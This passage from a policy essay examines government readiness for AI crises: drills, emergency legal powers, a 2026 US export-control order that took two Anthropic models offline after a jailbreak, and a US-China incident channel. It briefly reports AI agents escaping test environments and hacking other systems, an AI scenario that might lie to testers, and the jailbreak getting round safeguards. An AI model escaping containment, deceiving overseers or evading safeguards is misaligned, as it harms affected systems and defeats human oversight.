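Pressure can also come from a centre's own government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, reports a plan to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. The move could save time by putting the experts close to the people who decide, but critics quoted by ABC News fear that politics could shape or suppress the findings. If that happened, the government would respond faster with worse information, which is often a bad trade, judging by the formula above. For example, raising q from 0.8 to 1 while r falls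 from 0.7 to 0.6 would lower the value of waiting from 39 to 35.

### Rehearsing a crisis

The US government had to improvise in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force in the days after release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. A rehearsal might have exposed that problem when little was at stake, because somebody would have asked for the model and found that nobody could supply it. Two years earlier, Wasil and colleagues had recommended an AI emergency unit and regular drills.

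The cheapest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented crisis while the organisers feed them new information. CNAS wants regular exercises that include companies and nonprofits. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors want AI scenarios added to Australia's national exercise programme. They argue that AI developers and data-centre operators don't know the country's emergency system and should learn it before a crisis. Treating an AI incident as a cyberattack could also involve the wrong people. For instance, a chatbot could coach someone in making a biological weapon without anyone breaking into a computer.

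Wasil and colleagues wrote a scenario that would make a good script for a crisis exercise because the evidence never becomes clear, so participants would have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In it, one generation of AI speeds up a company's research two- or threefold, and the next speeds it up tenfold. The new system seems helpful, but its testers doubt they could tell if it were lying. Some worried employees don't know whom in government to call. Officials have heard of the danger but give it a lower priority than China and AI-enabled weapons. The initial two- or threefold speedup no longer seems far-fetched, since METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace.

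### Who has exercised

In November, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compared 24 countries. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. The researchers looked for public evidence up to the end of August and placed each country in one of five tiers on 22 indicators. They treat the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

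| Capacity | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Monitoring AI risks | 16 of 24 |
| Responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards | around 40% |
| Sharing information and exercising across borders | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |

More countries monitor for threats than are ready to respond to them. Even the 16 countries may be slow to notice an incident, because a country can reach the second tier for monitoring with just a responsible office and regular risk reports, which aren't a way to detect an attack under way.

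At least seven countries have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, as this is required for the top two tiers for cross-border work. The number may be higher, because a country that took part but had no sharing agreement or joint guidance would rank lower. Some of these exercises were probably cyber drills with an AI element rather than rehearsals for loss of control, because the evidence came partly from networks such as APCERT, which links computer emergency teams in the Asia-Pacific region.

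The comparison is less clear about domestic preparation. Its top two tiers for incident response require an emergency plan that covers AI and either an exercise or the handling of a real incident, so a country could qualify without ever rehearsing. Grundy and Sadler say that only China has a national plan for an AI crisis. China's February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security beside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set out severity levels and four phases of response. Their claim may be consistent with the comparison, which accepts any official procedure that covers AI, so a few lines in a cyber plan might be enough.

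None of the criteria concerns speed, and a country gets the same credit whether its officials reached a decision within an hour or never reached one.

### What an exercise can measure

A tabletop exercise normally begins when the organisers tell everybody what has happened. This skips detection and often the search for a cause, which together took 13 of the 30 days in the invented example. Discussing an order also doesn't test whether it would take effect. The exercise does cover notifying, assembling, confirming authority and deliberating, which took 14 days. A government could therefore do well in the exercise and still be slow in a real crisis.

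Organisers could test more by sending the duty officer a realistic alert without warning. About two thirds of the agents' actions in the July attack fell on a weekend, so some drills should too. An observer could record when the duty officer read the alert, when she reached a lawyer, and when a minister chose a measure, so that organisers can see which step to shorten next.

Judgement is much harder to measure. If every drill simulates a real emergency, participants will learn to raise the alarm every time, so some drills should be false alarms in which the right answer is to do nothing. The share of correct answers then gives an estimate of r. In the earlier example, waiting beat committing in advance only if officials were right at least 58% of the time. If a team's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of the estimate (its typical error) after n independent drills is the square root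 of 0.7 × 0.3 / n. With ten drills that is about 14 percentage points, more than the 12 points between 58% and 70%. Reducing it to 6 points would take nearly 60 drills, or more than one a week for a year. Few ministers would do that many, but technical staff could work through short cases built from old incident logs.

It is also hard to show that exercises improve real responses. Serious AI incidents are still rare, and if governments that run exercises respond faster, the reason may be that they have more money. The World Internet Conference found that high-income countries were better prepared overall. A government could test whether practice makes its duty staff faster by drilling half of them and giving both halves the same surprise alert a month later, though this would measure performance in a drill, not in a real crisis.

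## Legal powers prepared in advance

Officials who have agreed on a measure still need a law that lets them order it. In the invented 30-day example, lawyers took 5 days to confirm that one existed. Governments can do most of this work beforehand. A legislature can enact a power and leave it unused until officials need it. A government can draft a law or treaty without adopting it, so that the text is ready if opinion shifts. Legislators can also let an agency set a definition, so that the agency can extend an existing power to a new kind of AI system without another vote.

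| Preparation | Example | Work left for the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted power | US export control law | Issue an order and defend it in court |
| Text drafted but not adopted | A treaty held in reserve | Sign, vote and ratify |
| Definition an agency can update | The list of goods that need an export licence | Add an entry |

### Drafts held in reserve

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that states draft in calm times and adopt in a crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. Governments agreed on it faster because an American-led draft had been ready for years. Chatham House sets three conditions for such drafts. States must settle the core in advance, including the scope, the main obligations and the general approach to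 compliance. The text must be modular, so that governments can fit it to the crisis and amend it later. Those who implement it should be able to use existing enforcement bodies.

The Kigali draft shortened the negotiation once governments wanted a deal, but they didn't want one until years after it was written. In a two-week window, governments would still have to sign, and many would need their parliaments' consent. Chatham House also suggests postponing the hardest questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until states are asked to approve the text. That makes drafting easier, but those questions are the most likely to delay signing in an emergency.

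Protocols inside an existing institution are probably quicker to adopt than a treaty, because nobody has to ratify them. For example, Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. But a body like this can only coordinate governments, so it can't order a company to switch anything off.

### What Britain lacks

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had concluded that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. The government's safeguards rely heavily on voluntary commitments from companies, according to Whittaker's *Preparing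 for AI Emergencies*. The Centre wants officials to have emergency powers to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models, TIME reports.

Ministers may soon have a chance to add these powers, because the UK Government (2026) has asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the general emergency law. Britain once prepared much more thoroughly. According to Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, it entered the Second World War with emergency laws already in place and a "War Book" that gave each department checklists, staffing rosters and step-by-step instructions. Parliament could check the emergency powers, and their drafters had designed them to be reversible. The government stopped keeping a War Book in 2004.

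The Centre's proposed powers would still address only part of the problem, because most frontier developers are American. A British minister could keep a dangerous model from the British public but could not stop it running in a data centre in Texas.

### Two models withdrawn in a day

The United States already had a usable power in June 2026, although Congress had written it for another purpose. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around some of those safeguards.

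| Date (2026, Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
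| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter and about three days after the release. The prepared government in the invented example needed 12 days.

Part of this speed was luck. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to have a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned the jailbreak, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, so officials would probably have heard anyway. The NSA had also been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so some of the deliberation had already taken place.

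The White House says it spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic and used export controls as a last resort, Digital Today reports. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave no details of the threat when they set the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter also gave no specifics. A company can quickly switch off a model without knowing exactly what the government objects to, but it needs that information to fix the model quickly.

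### Whether a prompt is an export

Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it decide what companies need a licence to send abroad. It normally makes such rules in public and takes comments, but it can avoid that delay by sending a single company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never applied export controls to the use of an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

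The letter covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under the rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so a rule about foreigners led it to shut the models down for everyone, including Americans. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

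The legal case for restricting foreigners' access to Fable is weak in places. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners from everywhere. It also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology. The harder problem is that someone who prompts Fable sees only the reply, never the model's weights or code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce could answer that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training on its replies. But the same regulations let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners inside the country, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it.

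Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. If a reply contains information that somebody needs to build a controlled cyberweapon, the reply might count as technology under the regulations. But that argument covers only dangerous replies, so a ban on all foreign use would also need evidence that Anthropic's filters don't work. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

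Better preparation could have made the power much clearer. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January, was one of the drafts that could have been law by June. It would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The Biden administration had also added model weights to the list of controlled items, but Commerce can remove items as quickly as it can add them, and it withdrew that rule in May 2025.

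Officials evidently acted on an arguable reading of the law and left the dispute for later, which cut the legal step from days to hours. This method depends on the company obeying. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied the same evening while publicly disagreeing. A company that kept its model running and went to court could have used up much of a two-week window.

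### Whether the order was a good decision

Anthropic argues that the government overreacted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested on this could do the same, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

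Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the test is reasonable, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new does little harm. The government was partly worried about something else. An official told Axios that no other company's model reached the level of Mythos. If the public version of such a capable model had one hole in its safeguards, it might have others. Anthropic replies that it had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin. Deciding between these views takes testing, and officials had roughly a day. They did have the NSA review Amazon's findings, and it judged the evidence sufficient.

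Later events support each side a little. A US official told Axios that the government's AI testing centre and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. The final version blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that researchers at the testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the emergency was probably smaller than it looked on 12 June.

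A hasty halt can still be sensible if officials can reverse it with little disruption, as with Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers. But reversing this one took 18 days, and hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model. Foreign customers also learned that Washington could switch off an American model without notice. An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expects this to make them less willing to commit to one.

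The reset was slow largely because nobody had agreed what would count as a fix. Agency heads approved the changes one by one. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Regulators could adopt a scale like this in advance and still choose their response when a jailbreak is found. They should be careful about letting the companies write it alone, because Amazon and Anthropic disagreed about this jailbreak.

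The same order would be much less useful against other dangers. Fable ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it loses that control, and export controls can then work only at other chokepoints (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Supreme Court has also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, according to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026). If a company uses a model only internally, an export order could keep foreign employees away from it, but American employees could keep it running.

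### A licensing system without a law

One order changed how other companies behaved. Someone familiar with the Anthropic affair told Axios that companies would "not screw with the White House" from then on. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). President Trump's June executive order described its testing framework as voluntary, but ten days later the government forced a company to withdraw two models. Conner argues that this and the request to OpenAI gave the executive control over releases with no explicit authority from Congress and no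 public rules. He imagines a White House that names one political party as a "trusted partner", gives it the newest models before an election and refuses them to the other party. In October, he noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

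Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June directive the preclearance system that the executive order had ruled out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as an involuntary approval regime.

The federal government had passed no strict AI law, roughly as Winter and Bullock recommend, but it acquired a licensing system anyway. This complicates the argument that governments should build capacity and postpone rules. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, this can happen because Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to use unless the government is willing to consider wider safety rules. Such orders are easy to withdraw, but the expectation they create may last. Winter and Bullock could fairly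 reply that the government had also neglected most of the capacities they list, including a clear legal basis for collecting information.

### Europe's unused powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). These powers took effect twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

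By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, four months after the powers took effect, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

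A direct comparison with June would be unfair to the Commission. By August OpenAI had stopped the evaluation and shut down the models behind most of the attack, so officials had no running system to switch off. An investigation that may end in a large fine also requires carefully gathered evidence. Nothing published suggests that the Commission considered an emergency restriction and failed to agree on one in time.

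Still, four months is a long time to spend on preliminary questions, and the delay may partly come from one of the Act's definitions. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on the market but little power over the test in which the trouble began. The Act itself sets the terms of this exemption, as it does for when a modified model counts as a new one, so officials can't correct them during an incident.

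The American and European cases suggest that having a power has little effect on how quickly officials use it. The American order came quickly because the President wanted it, one department could issue it, and officials believed the danger was immediate. European officials had a clearer mandate but a less urgent case and a dispute about scope. Neither case shows that having a power ready improves judgement, because in the American case in June the serious testing came after the decision, and European officials have not yet made a decision.

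### The case against emergency powers

If officials can use a power within hours, they can also abuse it that quickly. For this reason, Winter and Bullock do not propose any large expansion of emergency authorities such as the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. They concede that the classic AI disasters, such as a loss of control or a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, call above all for quick and decisive executive action. But they think AI has also increased the danger from governments, because a government could use powerful AI to entrench itself.

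One example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. The department wanted a contract that allowed it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no US company had received before. Defence contractors could no longer use Anthropic's models in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

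Winter and Bullock think the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company for a lawful position in a negotiation. But they point out that in a real emergency, a government might need to cut a company out of defence supply chains or force it to change a model. So legislators can't solve the problem by banning a list of measures.

They published this in April, and the export order two months later raised the same doubt. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, celebrated the order online, and officials had no reported plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. On the other hand, Bessent, who started the affair, had earlier helped bring Anthropic back into contact with the White House, and the controls ended within three weeks. Conner, a strong critic, grants that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration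 might have done the same. Because the government kept its reasons secret, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety measure or a reprisal.

### What leaving the powers out costs

A government that has no power to give developers orders has to ask them to act. In the earlier example of a government choosing between two policies, if developers agree half the time, the chance of responding in time falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If officials identify the situation correctly 70% of the time, the value of waiting then falls from 39 to 17, which is less than the 25 from committing to a policy now. Waiting remains the better choice only if developers agree at least 68% of the time.

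It is unknown how often companies would actually agree to such requests. Anthropic refused when officials asked it to withdraw its models, but complied when they ordered it to. OpenAI accepted a request two weeks later, but by then it had seen what could follow a refusal. Voluntary cooperation probably depends partly on officials having the power to compel it, so omitting that power may do more harm than it appears to.

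A vindictive government could misuse the power in any year, but the power adds 22 points in this example only if the emergency happens. If the chance of an emergency is 10%, the power is worth 2.2 points in advance. Winter and Bullock's caution is therefore reasonable if the choice is between a broad power and none.

In practice, governments rarely lack any legal power to act. The choice in June was between stretching an export law and using whatever other old statute the lawyers could find. A narrow power written for dangerous models could be safer than either, because legislators could attach conditions to it. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes a critic, Phillips-Robins, who argues that export rules are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should ask Congress for a proper law. Days before the letter arrived,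 Amodei had called for the government to have a similar power to block models that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

The weakness of this proposal is that the new power may not replace the old ones. If the new procedure is demanding, an impatient president could return to export controls. To prevent this, the statute would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict access to a model on safety grounds.

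### What the safeguards cost in time

An expiry date does not delay an emergency order, because officials can issue the order first and justify it later. If the June order had expired after 14 days, it would have ended on 26 June unless Commerce renewed it with reasons. On that day, Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls altogether. An expiry date would have made little difference to the length of the ban, but it would have forced officials to justify any extension. Expiry dates protect less well when governments renew emergency orders out of habit.

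Legislative review is a weaker check if legislators must act to end an order. Conner suggests letting Congress override an order, but Congress passes few laws, and the President could veto most of them. A stronger check would let the order lapse unless Congress approves it within, say, 60 days, since inaction would then end the restriction. Legislators also need to know about the order. Commerce never announced its June letter, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Conner's demand for compulsory disclosure is probably the least burdensome safeguard, as long as officials can withhold the technical details of a weakness.

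Courts can review orders that a legislature ignores, but they work slowly. Legion Legaltech, one of the parties affected by the June order, sued eleven days after it, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A judge might need more than a week just to hear both sides. The company with the strongest case may also prefer not to sue. Anthropic negotiated instead, and a US official told Axios that the company had come to see it needed to be on the government's side. A statute could help by requiring a hearing within a few days of any order, with the order staying in force until then. The government could still respond to an emergency without delay, and mistaken orders would end sooner.

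Chatham House proposes contingency powers to demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. It also wants the powers to activate automatically under stated conditions, which would settle part of the decision in advance.

Winter and Bullock also suggest standards for measuring how reliably the government's own AI systems refuse illegal orders, followed by a law that bars officials from using systems that do badly. This safeguard would matter most if AI did the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom might refuse an unlawful command that a compliant machine would obey. It would have made no difference in June, when people wrote and signed the letter. It would also be hard to apply where the law is unclear. If law professors disagree about whether a prompt is an export, there is no obvious right answer for an AI asked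 to enforce the ban.

It also would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. The department had asked for any lawful use, which a law-following system would allow. Anthropic objected to some uses whether or not they were legal.

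## Emergency lines between governments

A government's legal powers over AI mostly end at its border. If a system in a Chinese data centre began attacking American hospitals, Washington would have to ask Beijing to switch it off. An emergency line, or hotline, is a connection that two governments set up in advance for such messages.

AI incidents already cross borders. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but the same behaviour on a Chinese ministry's server might have looked like espionage.

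### What a line can carry

In an AI crisis, a government might want to send any of these four messages.

| Message | What the sender has to know | What the recipient has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that an incident is spreading | That one of its country's systems is active abroad, and roughly where | Reach the people who run the networks under attack |
| A denial of hostile intent | That none of its own agencies is behind the attack | Check at least some of the evidence |
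| A request for a shutdown | Which company or data centre the attack comes from | Order the shutdown and make the company obey |
| A proposal to act together | What it is willing to do, and when | Commit its own government within hours |

Before the United States and China agreed on a channel this autumn, Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposed one for cases such as a malfunctioning autonomous system, or model weights that a criminal group steals and spreads. A hotline already connected the two capitals and a Defense Telephone Link connected their militaries, but Logogram found both lacking in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. An officer who answers the defence link may have nobody nearby who can interpret an AI agent's logs.

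Even with an emergency line, a government can warn others only about what it knows. The US government could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents before 20 July, when the company itself made the connection. Warnings between governments therefore depend on the domestic reporting duties described earlier.

### The Washington–Moscow line

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963 and opened the link on 30 August. It was a teleprinter connection, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave the leaders time to think and could not be misheard. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated. Operators tested the link every hour, often by sending passages of literature. The memorandum required each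 government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require a reply.

The first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson that morning, and the two exchanged about 20 messages over the next six days. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled having to get it connected to the White House, nearly four years after the line opened. Hourly tests had kept the machines working but had not exposed the missing connection.

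On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. American carrier aircraft headed for the ship, in waters the Soviet navy was watching. Johnson told Kosygin over the emergency line that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin answered that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

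Nobody can tell whether Moscow would have misread the aircraft without Johnson's message. But the message was fairly easy to believe, because Soviet ships could see where the aircraft went. A government that receives a similar message about an AI agent in its networks may have no such way to check it.

### What each side published in September

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security. President Xi Jinping visited Washington soon afterwards, and both governments announced an agreement when the visit ended. *U.S. And China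 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

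President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American text probably doesn't limit the line to systems far beyond human ability. Although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, the Chinese text doesn't contain it. The difference is harmless for now, but officials using the line will need terms that mean the same thing to both sides. The Chinese word *anquan* is more awkward because it means both "safety" and "security". Unless the two sides agree on vocabulary, a translator might have to guess whether a message about an *anquan* incident describes an accident or an attack.

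The governments have announced little else about the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes adds that neither government has said who will staff it or what should happen after an alert.

| Condition for a working line | Washington–Moscow, 1963 | US–China AI channel |
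|---|---|---|
| Staff | Operators at both ends around the clock | Not published |
| When to use it | In an emergency, as the leaders judge | For "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined |
| Authentication | Encryption with one-time keys | Not published |
| Translation | By the recipient | Not published |
| Tests | Every hour | Not published |
| Authority at the other end | The head of government | Not published |
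| Duty to reply | None, only a duty to deliver the message | Not published |

Some of these conditions matter more for AI than they did in 1963. Software can now imitate a minister's voice, so officials would need codes exchanged beforehand to confirm the sender's identity. Staffing matters because Beijing is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington, so a call made during office hours in one capital will always reach the night staff in the other. Two leaders who already knew what a nuclear emergency was might have managed with undefined categories, but a duty officer with a strange server log needs an example to compare it with.

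The Soviet and American governments had their line running 71 days after they signed the 1963 memorandum. By 5 December, 71 days after the White House announced the AI channel, neither government appears to have announced that it works. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI channel, because the 1963 memorandum came with a technical annex and followed months of negotiation.

### What happened in November

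On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, though he spoke of it as something they had yet to establish. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

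Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but hadn't defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel.

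The presidents talked about AI in November, as planned, but it is much less clear whether the dialogue itself met. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for it. A conversation between two presidents is a poor substitute for a meeting of officials to settle who answers the phone. The next obvious chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two leaders also want different things from the talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for joint work on AI's security risks while Trump opposed global regulation. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had already warned in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An emergency line is compatible with both positions because it requires no regulation.

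### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had emergency lines since the late 1990s, and the record is discouraging.

| Date | Event | What happened to the call |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade, which Washington calls an accident | President Jiang Zemin speaks to President Clinton about a week later |
| April 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan island | For hours the US ambassador can't reach anyone with authority; China holds the crew for 11 days |
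| February 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declines a call from the US defence secretary |

China's defence ministry later explained the 2023 refusal by saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. This suggests that the two governments see emergency lines differently. American officials treat a line as safety equipment that matters most when relations are worst, while Chinese leaders have tended to treat a conversation as a sign of good relations, which they can withhold to show displeasure. A subordinate in Beijing may also be unwilling to take a call before the leadership has agreed on a position. Kurt Campbell, then the White House official responsible for Asia, complained in 2021 that American calls had rung for hours in an empty room.

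In each of these cases China was the injured party, or thought it was, so its leaders had little wish to hear an American explanation. The same could easily happen after an AI incident. If a model from an American company damaged Chinese infrastructure, Washington would be calling to deny hostile intent when Beijing was angriest. A delay as long as the one in 1999 would use up half of a two-week window.

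Some emergency calls have gone better. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Li took both calls. The two men had known each other for about five years.

### Regular contact before a crisis

That acquaintance supports the argument of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California nonprofit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before they face an emergency. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends a standing forum modelled partly on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. It argues that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

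The maritime talks are a less reassuring model than they sound. Governments can easily suspend regular contact when relations sour, which is when it would be most useful. The talks began in 1998, but the ambassador's calls still went unanswered three years later. In August 2022, six months before the balloon, China cancelled the talks in protest at the House speaker's visit to Taiwan.

Talks on AI have been fragile too. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. That channel and the State Department post behind it both ended with the change of administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to American staffing.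 In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, an American diplomat recalls earlier talks that turned into airings of grievances or stalled over unrelated issues.

A government can reduce this risk by giving the job to career officials and holding meetings at a level too low to be worth cancelling. Two duty officers exchanging a test message every morning are less visible than a delegation in Geneva. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, such as joint or parallel exercises and talks on terminology. Exercises would also test whether the line reaches the right office.

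### Which days a line saves

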